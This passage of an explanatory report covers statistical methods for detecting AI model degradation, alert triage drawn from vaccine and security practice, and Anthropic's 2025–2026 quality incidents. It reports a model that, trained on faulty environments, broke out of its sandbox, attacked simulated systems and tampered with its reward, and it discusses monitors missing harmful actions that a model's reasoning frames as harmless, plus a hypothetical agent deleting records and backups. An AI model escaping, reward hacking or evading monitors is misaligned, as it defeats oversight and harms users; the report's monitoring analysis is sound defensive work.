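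The PRR can also miss a real problem. If an outage added 1,000 complaints about slowness to the new version's total, flattery's share would drop to 3% and the PRR to 1.5, below the threshold, even though users had complained about flattery just as often. And if a fault makes the model worse at everything, every kind of complaint may rise together, leaving the ratios unchanged. Disproportionality therefore suits specific faults such as flattery, and a responder has to count complaints per conversation to detect a general decline in quality.

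Publicity can produce all the numbers in the table without any change in the model. Suppose the new version would normally have drawn 20 flattery complaints and 940 others, a share of 2.1%, much like the older versions. Then a screenshot goes viral, and users who notice flattery become three times as likely to report it. The 20 complaints become 60, and the PRR is 3.0. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review by Pfizer staff (Gandhi, Iannacone et al., 2025), names media attention as a possible bias in early vaccine monitoring but does not estimate its size. Drug safety researchers do discount signals on such grounds. The editorial *Vaccine and infectious disease informatics* describes a study of a vaccine given in pregnancy, in which researchers attributed the prominent pregnancy-related signals to reporting because they matched normal rates.

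If the older version is still in use, a responder can check whether flattery complaints about it rose on the same days, as they should if publicity is the cause. This check is imperfect because people may complain mainly about the version in the news. A better check is to have someone grade random conversations from both versions for flattery, without knowing which version produced each one. Publicity affects this result much less because the sample doesn't depend on who chose to complain.

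### Checking every day

A 5% significance level means that a test raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing is wrong. A team that tests each day's complaints separately for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³⁰). If it tracks 20 kinds of complaint, it will run 600 tests and should expect about 30 false alarms. Retesting a growing total increases the risk less, because each day's total includes the earlier data, but testing it 20 times still raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 25%.

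Waiting until the end of the month and testing once would solve this, but a responder can't wait that long. Sequential tests allow repeated looks while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm fixed. The statistician Abraham Wald published the original one, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. At each look, the analyst works out how much more likely the data would be if the problem were real than if nothing had changed. For complaint counts, with μ complaints expected, c received, and a suspected increase by a factor of r, that ratio is

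$$\text{LR}=r^{\,c}\,e^{-(r-1)\mu}$$

For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss, Wald's rule is roughly to raise the alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches 16, conclude that complaints have not risen when it falls to 0.21, and keep watching otherwise.

The analyst has to choose r in advance, and the result can depend on that choice. Suppose a company expects 200 complaints and gets 240. If it is looking for a 20% rise, the ratio is about 43 and the test raises an alarm, but if it is looking for a doubling, the ratio is far below 0.21 and the test gives the all-clear. Davis, who helped build the US system for monitoring vaccines, recalls that his team got opposite answers about one vaccine depending on which increase they had chosen to look for.

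Their colleague Martin Kulldorff solved this with the maximized test, or maxSPRT. At each look, it uses the increase that best fits the data, here 240/200 = 1.2. Picking the best fit favors finding a problem, so the alarm threshold has to be higher. The user sets only the acceptable chance of a false alarm and the maximum length of monitoring.

A sequential test can also raise an alarm after a single early event, which is rarely useful for a product already on sale. Kulldorff and Silva, in *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, studied a rule that forbids an alarm until a minimum number of events has occurred. They found that this rule can make detection both more likely and faster on average, at the same overall risk of a false alarm. Because the test can no longer raise false alarms on the first few events, it can use a lower threshold later.

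These tests mostly suit a product under suspicion from its first day, but a chatbot may work well for months and then get worse overnight. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as change-point detection, where results follow one pattern until an unknown moment and another afterwards, and the task is to raise an alarm soon after the change. A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each day the analyst takes the number of complaints, subtracts the normal level and a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero whenever it goes negative. The total stays low through ordinary bad days but builds up during a lasting rise until it crosses a threshold.

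### How often the vaccine alarms were right

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health care organizations, has applied such tests to data from real patients' medical records, which also show how many people received a vaccine and stayed well. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of weekly monitoring in a population of 9.2 million people a year. The project monitored five vaccines for five to seven possible harms each, all chosen in advance.

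Nine of the ten signals proved spurious. The real one concerned a single injection that vaccinated against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. According to Davis, children who received it had about twice the risk of seizures as children who got the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection (ratio 1.98, confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). Nearly all the seizures were from fever. The authorities then recommended separate injections for the first dose in young children.

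Chance probably explains only a minority of the nine. Testing five vaccines for five to seven harms each makes 25 to 35 tests, and with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, chance alone would produce between one and two on average. Yih and colleagues list chance alongside poor estimates of the normal rate, changes over time in how doctors coded diagnoses, errors in the records, and unsuitable comparison groups. Sequential tests adjust for repeated looks at the data but not for a wrong baseline.

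In its early trials, the project found that an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had suggested. Davis explains that recorded seizures had been rising for years, most likely because the health plans were getting better at collecting data, which made the newer vaccine look worse. After the team adjusted for this trend, the results showed that the newer vaccine was safer. A company that makes its complaint button easier to find will see a similar rise in complaints, and may wrongly blame a model it released that month.

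Early users can also differ from later ones. Gandhi and colleagues cite the shingles vaccine Shingrix. Monitoring first showed a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, but the increase did not last as more people received the vaccine. They note that people at higher risk tend to get new vaccines first. The first users of a new model are probably heavy users with strong opinions, so comparing their complaints with everyone's from the month before is biased against the new model. Randomly assigning users to the old or new version over the same period avoids both this problem and the drifting baseline.

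Alarms that are wrong nine times in ten may still be worth having if each takes little work to check. The project's data have also helped calm fears that began elsewhere. In 2005, when reports linked a new meningitis vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, the weekly figures showed no increase, and vaccination continued.

### Claude in August and September 2025

In both of Anthropic's published cases of declining quality, users were right, but the company's own tests at first failed to reproduce the problems users reported. The 2025 case involved three separate bugs.

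The misrouting bug sent short requests to servers set up for very long documents. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected from 0.8% to a peak of 16%. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the company did not immediately connect them with the change.

The harm was also uneven. Once a wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to answer that user's next messages too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. People who reached Claude through Amazon or Google were far less affected, with misrouting peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon and under 0.0004% on Google.

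A bug that corrupted Claude's output began on August 25. Some users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some got code with obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change responsible on September 2. This kind of bug should be easy to spot because English answers almost never contain stray Thai, so a handful of reports is enough to identify a real rise. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters.

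The third bug was in the step where Claude chooses its next word. New code exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips, so Claude sometimes discarded the most likely word. Since December 2024, Anthropic had been hiding this fault without realizing it, through a temporary fix for a related problem. It removed that fix in August because it thought it had solved the cause. The same question could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user reports that matched the bug. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too.

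An early public notice mentioned only one fault, which affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours and also affected Opus 4. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought this notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic later admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests and had no clear way to link complaints to particular changes. It promised to develop more sensitive tests and to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. The second promise probably matters more, because a test on a correctly configured server cannot detect that requests are going to a different one.

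### Claude Code in March and April 2026

This time the model itself had not changed. Anthropic traced the complaints to three decisions about the product built around it.

On March 4, after users complained that Claude Code seemed to freeze, Anthropic lowered its default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. In the company's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, which it judged a worthwhile trade. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and the company reversed the decision on April 7.

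On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude continued working but forgot why it had chosen its actions. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from engineers. They took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10.

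On April 16 Anthropic told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation the company removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider range of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the limits on April 20.

Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March and at first could not tell them from normal variation, as had happened in 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that some users felt "gaslit" by an initial response that implied nothing was wrong. Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 actions, and found that Claude had shifted towards changing code without reading it first. Her findings closely match the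 causes Anthropic later gave, though Anthropic's account does not confirm all of them. Her audit is far more useful to an investigator than a large number of posts saying that Claude has become stupid, because it describes what changed in a form others can check.

Anthropic says users made the fixes possible by sending feedback or posting specific, reproducible examples. It now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version customers get.

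These two cases do not show that waves of complaints are usually justified. Companies rarely publish long accounts of investigations that found nothing, so users had a valid complaint in nearly all the published cases.

### How many conversations it takes

The 2025 figures help explain why Anthropic found early complaints so hard to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that users complain about 3% of normal conversations and 15% of those that reach a faulty server. If the fault affects 0.8% of conversations, the overall complaint rate rises from 3% to 3.096%. If it affects 16%, the rate rises to 4.92%.

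A standard formula gives the number of conversations needed in each of two groups to tell complaint rates p₁ and p₂ apart:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Comparison | Complaint rates | Conversations per group |
|---|---|---|
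| All traffic before and after, 0.8% affected | 3% and 3.096% | about 500,000 |
| All traffic before and after, 16% affected | 3% and 4.92% | about 1,600 |
| Faulty servers and the rest | 3% and 15% | about 85 |

The first number is so large because the calculation squares the difference. Detecting a difference 20 times smaller takes up to 400 times as many conversations. If complaints were ten times rarer, which may be more realistic, all three numbers would be roughly ten times larger.

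A service with millions of users can collect 500,000 conversations quickly, but the formula assumes that the normal rate stays at exactly 3%. In practice the rate changes with the day of the week, the news and small changes to the product, and these changes would hide a rise of a tenth of a percentage point however much data the company had. The formula also assumes that complaints are independent. Repeated complaints from one user are not, so the company would need more conversations than the formula gives.

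Comparing the faulty servers with the rest at the same moment avoids most of this variation, because news and weekdays affect both groups. It also needs little data. When 0.8% of traffic goes to the faulty servers, the 85 affected conversations needed turn up among about 10,600. The company does not know in advance that it should compare servers, and might also have to compare hardware, regions, app versions and request length. But if it made 50 such comparisons and tightened the significance level fifty-fold to compensate, it would still need only about 190 conversations per group. Recording which server, version and settings produced each answer is therefore far more useful than collecting additional complaints.

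The same reasoning improves internal tests. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, recommends comparing two versions of a model question by question instead of by total score. Suppose both answer the same 1,000 questions and the new version scores three percentage points lower. If each gets about half right, treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points, so the drop could easily be chance. But suppose only one version is right on just 100 of the questions, the old one on 65 and the new one on 35. If the versions were equally good, the chance of a split at least that lopsided against the new one would be about 1 in 570, the same as the chance of 65 or more heads in 100 coin tosses.

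With this method, Kübler and colleagues could confidently attribute drops as small as 0.3% to a real decline. Questions on which both versions agree add nothing to the comparison, so a company can drop the questions unlikely to show a difference and run the rest more often. The method works only if the questions test whatever broke. It could have helped with the April 2026 word limits, but not with the memory bug unless somebody had thought to leave a test session idle for an hour.

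### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

The best-known earlier complaints of this kind were about GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, compared its March and June versions. In the first version of their paper, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many users took this as proof that they had been right.

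Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "not prime", so the test had measured a change in the model's usual answer rather than a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues' paper also reported that much less of GPT-4's code ran without editing, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as errors. When Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime, accuracy fell by less, from 84% to 51%.

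The critics were right that the paper did not show GPT-4 becoming less capable. It also did not show OpenAI secretly changing a model, because, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes, the two versions were openly different. But a change in a model's behavior can still break a customer's software, and a program that expected plain code would have failed on the formatting marks.

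Late in 2023, users began to call GPT-4 lazy because it left code unfinished and told them to write the rest. OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since November 11 and was investigating. In January 2024 it released a version intended to reduce the laziness. The users seem to have noticed something real, although most blamed a recent secret change, which did not fit OpenAI's account, so a responder can take a complaint seriously without accepting the user's theory of its cause.

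### Independent daily tests

Several outsiders now test commercial models on a schedule, so people can compare complaints about decline with a record. MarginLab started its tracker in response to Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. The tracker runs the current public version of Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists the change in success rate needed for significance: 13.8 percentage points for one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points for a week's 350, and 2.3 points for four weeks' 1,400.

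By those figures, the tracker would probably have missed the effect of the April 2026 word limits. It takes about four weeks of testing to detect a three-point drop, and even then it succeeds only about seven times in ten. Anthropic withdrew the limits after four days. Larger daily samples would help, but they cost more. DailyBench, an earlier project that tested five models four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

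AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* tests coding every four hours, and reasoning and tool use daily. It also runs a smaller hourly check for sharp drops. It applies a change-point method closely related to CUSUM to each set of tests separately, which is suited to detecting a sudden, lasting decline. *Did They Nerf Claude?* asks Claude models 50 expert-level science questions twice a day. Its maintainers removed 27 results from the record, 21 of them because the tracker had reached its own usage limit or part of the service had failed. Some of these could have looked like a decline in Claude if they had been left in. The site still cites the Stanford result on GPT-4 as a measured regression, without mentioning the objections to it.

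Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect that something about a model has changed. They send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token, a word or piece of a word, in reply. Some services also return the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers average them over 24 hourly requests and compare that with the average over the next 24. Checking one model hourly for a year costs about 14 cents, compared with $332 for a short multiple-choice test. In trials on altered models, this method was also better at detecting small changes.

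The researchers monitored 189 model services from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. Of the 37, 34 affected models whose weights are public, which customers might expect to stay the same. The researchers are known to have asked four providers about the changes, and none confirmed or explained one. xAI and Fireworks did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. Without that information from providers, nobody can say how many of the 37 changes were real.

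The method shows whether a model's output has changed, but not whether it has got worse. It also needs probabilities that only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on one large marketplace return. It would have struggled with both of Anthropic's cases. In one, 0.8% of requests were misrouted, so 24 hourly requests would most likely have included none that went to the wrong server. In the other, the 2026 faults were in the product, not in the service that such a test queries. A company can do better from inside by sending the same one-letter request to every group of servers and comparing the answers.

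## Sorting alerts by urgency

A company with all these tests and reporting channels will get more alerts than its staff can read. Computer security teams have had this problem for decades, and large organizations usually bring their alert analysts together in a security operations center. Some of their methods and mistakes carry over fairly directly to AI.

### What false alarms do to the people who read them

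*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the base-rate argument to software that looks for intruders. Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by two intrusions. If the software flagged all 20 of those records and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless ones, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

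Axelsson treated ten records as one event, so the second case comes to about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. One person has time to read 102 alarms, but Axelsson thought nobody would keep reading them carefully. He had no experiments from computer security, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. He also cited 1948 advice to burglars to tackle the alarm during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and so react more slowly.

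He acknowledges that his figures were assumptions, and the result depends on what counts as one event. The false alarm rate of an AI monitor also depends on this choice. If its errors are independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of messages will wrongly flag about 2% of conversations that are 20 messages long. A company should therefore measure false alarms in whatever unit its reviewers read.

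In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) asked security analysts about their alarms, surveying 20 people and then interviewing 21 from seven security operations centers. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. Respondents were evenly split on whether the tools often miss attacks. The 99% in the title is an unmeasured estimate from one lead analyst, who told the interviewers, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives".

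The interviews also showed that analysts use "false positive" for two different things. In a false alarm, nothing relevant to security has happened. In a "benign trigger", the software has correctly detected what it was set up to find, but the activity or condition has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may flag every computer with an outdated version of Java, and many companies knowingly keep such computers running. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consists mostly of benign triggers. This conclusion rests on what a few interviewees said, in a small, mainly British sample recruited through personal contacts. But it may explain why an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false positives a serious problem, since analysts may not blame the software for an alarm that is technically correct.

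AI monitors also have benign triggers. If a security company asks a chatbot to analyze a computer virus, a monitor that looks for virus code will correctly detect it and flag the conversation. Retraining the monitor to ignore virus code would be a mistake. The monitor needs information about who the customer is and what they have permission to do. Analysts in the interviews wanted the same kind of context. One team investigated a surge of strange network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. Anthropic now asks outside organizations to give their monitors the scope of each exercise when they test its unreleased models for hacking ability, so that the monitors can distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

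Context can also lead responders to dismiss an alert wrongly. The usual innocent explanation for alarming behavior by an AI model is "this is only a test", and it was wrong in Anthropic's 2026 testing incidents. Any alert exemption for tests should be narrow and should expire unless someone renews it.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million network alerts from four years at an American supercomputing center, or about 79,000 a day. Slides by Yang (2024) report 227 confirmed attacks there between 2002 and 2022, or about 11 a year. These figures don't give the share of alerts that were real, because they cover different periods and one attack can set off many alerts. Still, an analyst there could work for weeks without seeing a real attack.

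Alahmadi and colleagues retell the best-known case of an ignored alarm. In 2013 hackers broke into the American retailer Target and installed software to steal customers' card details. Target's new $1.6 million detection system found the malicious software. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security center in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The system could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say most security centers do the same because they don't trust the alarms enough to let an automatic response interrupt the business.

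### The 3CX alerts of March 2023

3CX makes software for phone calls over the internet and says it has more than 600,000 customers. In March 2023, hackers hid malicious code in its desktop app, and 3CX unknowingly sent the infected app to customers as an official update. Several security firms link the hackers to North Korea.

From March 22, the security company SentinelOne saw a spike in alerts about the 3CX desktop app, and its software blocked and quarantined the installers (SentinelOne, 2023). TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack* reports that over the following week, customers whose app had disappeared asked about it on 3CX's forum. The moderators appeared to blame a SentinelOne error and told customers to contact SentinelOne. On March 29, another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that the app was malicious. 3CX confirmed the attack on March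 30 and told customers to uninstall the app.

In a notice to customers, 3CX wrote that it had received reports from a third party on March 29, and did not mention the forum posts. TechTarget could not establish whether the company's security team had looked into the posts before that date. The mistake may have been that forum moderators did not routinely pass such posts on, rather than that an expert misjudged the evidence.

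The moderators' guess was understandable. That same week, Microsoft's antivirus software labeled many Zoom links as malicious, which Ullrich, head of research at the SANS Technology Institute, calls a false alarm. The 3CX update also looked normal because it came from 3CX's real update server and carried the company's digital signature, as a researcher at the security firm Huntress explained in Dark Reading's *Automatic Updates Deliver Malicious 3CX 'Upgrades' to Enterprises*. According to Huntress, part of the malicious code also waited seven days before contacting its controllers, so a customer who installed the update and watched for odd behavior might have seen nothing for a week.

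But neither the signature nor the source was good evidence that the file was safe. Zetter's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks* traces the attack to a 3CX employee who downloaded an infected trading program onto a personal computer in 2022. The hackers stole the employee's password and eventually reached the servers where 3CX builds and signs its software, so anything they added from then on would carry a valid signature. The file would have passed a signature check and a source check for the same reason, so the second check would have added little evidence, even though it would have felt like a separate test.

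The forum posts were similarly weak evidence that the file was malicious. If 20 customers all use SentinelOne, their reports reflect only one product's assessment of the file. An alert from a different product would have added much more, and by the time of the announcement at least two others, Sophos and ESET, had flagged the app. A moderator could have asked customers whether any other antivirus program had flagged it and forwarded the answers to 3CX's engineers.

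Ullrich thinks the delay probably did customers significant harm, though Zetter's timeline suggests the harm could have been much worse. The hackers seem to have gone on to target only a small number of the infected customers, including cryptocurrency firms, and there is no evidence that they stole any cryptocurrency before they were found out. 3CX's forum now has a *Security / Anti Virus Alerts* section, where staff promise to monitor posts about antivirus alerts and take them up with the company whose product raised the alert. This is an improvement because someone is now responsible for reading the posts. It would be better still if they also went to 3CX's own security team, since the antivirus company cannot repair an infected update.

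### The dismissed flags at Anthropic

The flags that Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed concerned training tasks, not a released product. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. A person had to rule on each environment that the automated monitors flagged, and faults appeared faster than staff could filter them out or repair them. In April the company froze all changes for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use, for faults ranging from broken tasks to rewards that a model could collect by cheating. It returned them to use only after fixing them.

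If about one environment in ten was faulty, the reviewers had much less reason to doubt an alert than the 3CX moderators did. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of faulty environments and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 environments, 100 of them faulty, it would flag 90 faulty and 45 sound, so two thirds of its flags would be right. The same monitor would be nearly useless for a fault that affects one conversation in 100,000. Reviewers who learn to distrust alerts in one job can easily do the same in another where faults are thousands of times more common.

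Anthropic does not say how many flags reviewers wrongly dismissed, or why. Workload pressure is a plausible reason. Some security centers judge analysts by how many cases they close, and dismissing a case closes it faster than fixing the problem. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags and also wants to make the flags more precise. It needs to do both, because stricter criteria alone would lengthen any backlog.

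Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty environments to learn what such environments can do. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This shows that the flags concerned an important problem, but because the experiment concentrated 80 bad environments in one model's training, it doesn't show how much harm came from the environments whose flags were wrongly dismissed.

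### Screening in two stages

Reviewers can take each alert seriously if a second check first removes most of the false ones. The hypothetical monitor described earlier flags about 10,090 conversations a day, of which 90 are harmful. Suppose a larger, slower language model rereads each flagged conversation and keeps 95% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones.

| | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
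|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |

The second check leaves about 186 alerts, which take a little over nine hours to read at three minutes each. Reading all 10,000 conversations that the first stage flagged would take more than 60 working days. The second check discards four or five harmful conversations and cannot recover the 10 that the first stage missed, so the whole system catches about 85 of the 100 harmful conversations. An expensive model is practical for the second check because it reads only 10,000 conversations instead of 10 million. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts worked in much the same way.

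The calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors. But if both stages use the same kind of monitor, an event that causes a false alert in the first may well cause one in the second.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 false alerts come from people writing crime novels with the chatbot's help, and that both models mistake fiction for real plans. The second check keeps all 1,000, along with 90 of the other 9,000. Reviewers get about 1,175 alerts, of which only 7% are real, compared with 46% without this shared error.

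Reviewers would notice that, because novels would fill their queue. A shared blind spot for real problems is much harder to see. Suppose that in 20 of the 90 harmful conversations, the model's written reasoning describes its actions as a harmless exercise, and the second check wrongly clears all 20 as a result. Reviewers would get about 66 real alerts instead of 85, but the share of alerts that are real would fall only from 46% to 40%, which would look like normal daily variation.

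A company should therefore choose a second check that uses different evidence, even if that check is somewhat less accurate when tested alone. If the first monitor reads the model's reasoning, the second could look only at the model's actions, such as which files it changed and which computers it contacted. Having another developer's model read the same reasoning would probably help only a little.

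### How security teams rank software flaws

Even with 186 alerts, responders have to decide which to read first. The most developed ranking methods in computer security are for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Companies learn of tens of thousands of new ones a year and cannot fix them all at once.

The oldest method in wide use is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which rates the severity of each flaw from 0 to 10. A flaw scores high if an attacker can use it remotely, without a password, and take over the whole machine. The basic score does not reflect whether anyone is likely to try. Many teams nevertheless repair every flaw that scores above 7.

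The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, or EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model recalculates it daily from facts such as whether working attack code is public. FIRST, the association of security response teams that maintains both systems, compared them on about 139,000 vulnerabilities in October 2023, using EPSS version 3. It counted how many of the flaws later exploited by attackers each rule would have caught.

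| Rule | Share of all flaws to repair | Share of exploited flaws caught | Share of repairs that dealt with an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The middle column is sensitivity and the last is positive predictive value. Ranking by probability takes about a twentieth of the work, but it misses more than a third of the flaws that attackers exploited. A team could catch more by choosing a cut-off below 10%, but it would have more repairs to make. These figures cover only detected attacks, and they describe an older model, since FIRST released a fourth version in March 2025.

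Since November 2021, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has kept a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and it orders civilian federal agencies to fix each one by a set date. By the end of 2025 the list had about 1,500 entries, well under 1% of all published vulnerabilities. An entry is strong evidence of a real threat because someone has already been attacked. For the same reason, the list lags behind attacks, and a flaw's absence from it is only weak evidence that the flaw is safe.

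Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute took a different approach in 2019 with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC. It is a decision tree, and its result is an action and not a number. In CISA's version, an analyst answers four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or is there at least public code that shows how?
- Could an attacker automate the attack?
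- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?
- How much do the organization's essential work and the public's well-being depend on the affected system?

The answers lead to one of four results. "Track" means repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means doing the same while watching more closely for changes. "Attend" means involving supervisors and repairing the flaw faster than normal. "Act" means involving the leadership and repairing the flaw as soon as possible.

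The main advantage of a decision tree is that everyone can see why a flaw was put in a particular group. Someone who disagrees can dispute one answer, which is much easier than disputing a score of 7.8. A tree also avoids adding up concerns that don't belong on one scale, which can let several mild ones outweigh a terrible one. But it sorts cases into only four groups, so a team with 50 flaws marked "Act" still has to decide where to begin. A person also has to answer the last question for each organization, while EPSS scores arrive automatically.

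AI incident response could use counterparts of all four, but it lacks the data to build one for EPSS. EPSS learns from a very large number of flaws and a record of which ones attackers later used. No such record exists of which early complaints about AI models turned out to matter. A severity score is possible, though the two trained reviewers in the MIT test agreed only weakly on severity. A decision tree needs the least data of the four, and its questions can be about facts.

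### A decision tree for model misbehavior

The tree below is an illustration of how a company might adapt SSVC. Nobody has tested it on real reports. It has four questions:

- Severity: if the report is true, has anyone lost money, data, access to an account, health or safety? If so, the harm is serious, and otherwise it is minor.
- Reversibility: can the company or the user fully undo a serious harm?
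- Exposure: how many users could run into the same fault? This is different from how many have complained. Each company would have to set its own line between few and many.
- Evidence: it is weak if there is only a description or a screenshot, fair if there is a complete conversation or log, and strong if staff have reproduced the fault or an independent source has confirmed it.

| Harm if the report is true | Weak evidence | Fair evidence | Strong evidence |
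|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, few users exposed | Log it | Log it | Investigate this week |
| Minor, many users exposed | Log it | Investigate this week | Investigate today |
| Serious but reversible, few users exposed | Investigate this week | Investigate today | Investigate today |
| Serious but reversible, many users exposed | Investigate today | Investigate today | Escalate now |
| Serious and irreversible, any number exposed | Investigate today | Escalate now | Escalate now |

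"Escalate now" means calling the person who can restrict or withdraw the product, at night if necessary. Whether that person should then restrict or withdraw it depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm and how much from failing to act on a real problem.

Two hypothetical reports arrive on the same morning. In the first, 400 users of a chatbot have pressed thumbs-down since yesterday's update because its answers have become curt, and a screenshot is spreading on social media. The harm is minor because nobody has lost anything, but many users are exposed because everyone has the update. The evidence is fair because staff have the rated conversations but have not yet compared the new version with the old. Under the tree, this report should be investigated this week.

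The second report is a single support ticket. A small business says it asked the company's coding agent to tidy up a folder, and the agent deleted the business's accounting records and then the backups. The business attached the full log. The loss is serious and apparently irreversible, and the evidence is fair, so under the decision tree the ticket should be escalated now. A score that multiplied severity by the number of complaints could easily have put the 400 complaints about curt answers first.

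New facts can change the result. If the business finds another copy of its records, the harm becomes reversible and, assuming many customers use the same agent, the case drops to "investigate today". If the business had sent only a screenshot, the result would also be "investigate today", and the first step would be to ask for the log. Weak evidence of irreversible harm should lead to a quick search for better evidence, because getting it often takes only one email.

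The tree would not have helped Anthropic much in early August 2025. Each complaint that Claude had got worse was weak evidence of a minor harm, so staff would have logged it and done nothing more. Logged complaints therefore have to be included in the statistical tests, or staff will miss the true ones.

People will also disagree about the first question, because flattery can seem like a minor fault and still lead someone to stop taking their medication. A company could deal with this by assuming serious harm for certain subjects, such as health, whatever the user has reported so far.

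### Sampling the alerts that nobody acted on

A team that dismisses thousands of alerts a day needs to know how many of them were real. Having someone reread a random sample of the dismissed alerts works much less well than one might expect when real problems are rare.

In the invented service, the second check discards about 9,900 alerts a day, of which four or five are real. An auditor who rereads 300 of them will most likely find no real ones. A common rule of thumb is that if a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). For 300 alerts that limit is 1%, or 99 of the 9,900, so a clean sample would not rule out that the second check had discarded all 90 real alerts. To show that it discards fewer than nine a day, the auditor would need a clean sample of about 3,300, which would take 165 hours to read.

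An easier way to find out what a check discards is to plant known cases. Staff take harmful conversations from past incidents or write new ones, mix them into the ordinary flow, and count how many the check keeps. If it keeps all of 60 planted cases, it probably discards fewer than 5% of similar cases. Planted cases test only for problems that somebody has already thought of, so staff still need some random sampling to find the others.

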